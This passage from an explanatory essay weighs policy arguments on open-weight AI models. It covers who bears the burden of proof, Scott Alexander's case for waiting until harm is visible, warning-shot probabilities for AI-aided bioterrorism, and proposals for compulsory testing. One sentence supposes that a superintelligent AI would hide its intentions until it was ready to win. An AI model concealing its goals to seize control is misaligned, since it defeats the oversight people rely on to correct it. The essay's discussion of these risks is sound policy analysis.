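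dri.es' *Responsibility follows control*, a blog essay, would allow the government to block a release only on extraordinary evidence that safeguards in products and rules on use could not prevent a serious danger in time. It accepts that irreversibility is the strongest argument for restricting open weights. The difference from Tse and colleagues is over who has to prove what. In biology this could decide the outcome, because the largest laboratory trial could neither confirm nor exclude a moderate benefit from AI. A developer that had to prove its model safe might have to withhold it, and a government that had to prove it dangerous would fail.

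### Alexander's case for waiting

Scott Alexander, who is neutral about open weights, argues in Astral Codex Ten that people worried about AI should wait until harm is visible before campaigning for restrictions.

Alexander first argues that people resent even small sacrifices to prevent a future disaster, but accept drastic measures once something has gone wrong. Campaigners should therefore use their limited influence on prevention only where waiting for the first harm would be too late. Alexander thinks a takeover by superintelligent AI meets that condition, because such a system would hide its intentions until it was ready to win. But Alexander also thinks the lead of closed models limits the danger of a takeover by open ones, as described earlier.

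Hacking doesn't meet the condition. Criminals might do billions of dollars of damage, but Alexander expects governments to act long before the internet collapses. This is plausible if officials can tell what caused the damage, but when people run models privately, officials may see the damage without knowing that open weights contributed to it.

Alexander makes a bolder assumption about biology. He notes that the median attack on Wikipedia's list of bioterrorism by non-state groups killed nobody, and argues that AI will make attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. He therefore expects an attack with a few victims to come before a far deadlier one and frighten governments into a ban.

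Alexander names the strongest objection, which is that attacks are so rare, and AI improves so fast, that nobody may attempt one between the stage when AI-aided attacks would be mild and the stage when they would be dangerous. If the dangerous stage comes a year after the mild one, and would-be attackers make one attempt every five years on average, the chance of at least one warning in that year is only 18%. It rises to 63% with one attempt a year and to over 99% with five. Alexander expects AI to make attempts more frequent as well as deadlier, and thinks hacking alone would get governments' attention.

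Events so far give some reason to doubt that a first harm would lead to a ban. No government has banned open weights in response to the plots and attacks that Tech Against Terrorism has linked to help from AI, open or closed. The American government considered restrictions on Chinese models in July but dropped them within weeks, even though the Hugging Face break-in was recent news.

That retreat does support another of Alexander's premises, that the coalition in favour of open weights is too strong to beat in advance. Alexander also thinks the coalition may be right about the benefits, since open models let people own their AI instead of depending on a few companies. On this view, little is lost by waiting, and defenders get a chance to show that they can cope.

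### The case for acting first

Özcan and colleagues reject waiting for clear evidence of harm. They argue that the absence of a catastrophe so far is not evidence of safety, because without testing in advance, people may learn that a model is dangerous only after criminals have used it, when its weights would already be widely distributed.

Alexander's plan has a serious problem, because a ban after the first attack would not remove the models already in circulation. If investigators took six months to trace an attack to an open model, and a legislature took another year to pass a ban, developers would have published a year and a half of stronger models by then. The ban would come too late if the danger grew from mild to extreme within a year, but Alexander's plan could work well if that took ten years.

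A developer that withholds a model can still publish it later, so delaying by mistake does less lasting damage than publishing by mistake. This argument supports delaying release for a month of testing. It is weaker as an argument for a permanent ban, which would deprive researchers and defenders of useful models every year, and weaker still if a competitor is about to publish an equally capable model.

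Compulsory testing could give both sides much of what they want. Alexander accepts otherwise good policies that happen to hinder open weights, and Özcan and colleagues want developers to show that a model is safe before publishing it. Legislators could also decide now what would trigger stricter rules, such as a laboratory trial in which an open model clearly helps beginners, or an attack that investigators trace to an open model. That would let people keep the benefits of open models for now, and save much of the year that a legislature would otherwise spend arguing after the harm was done.
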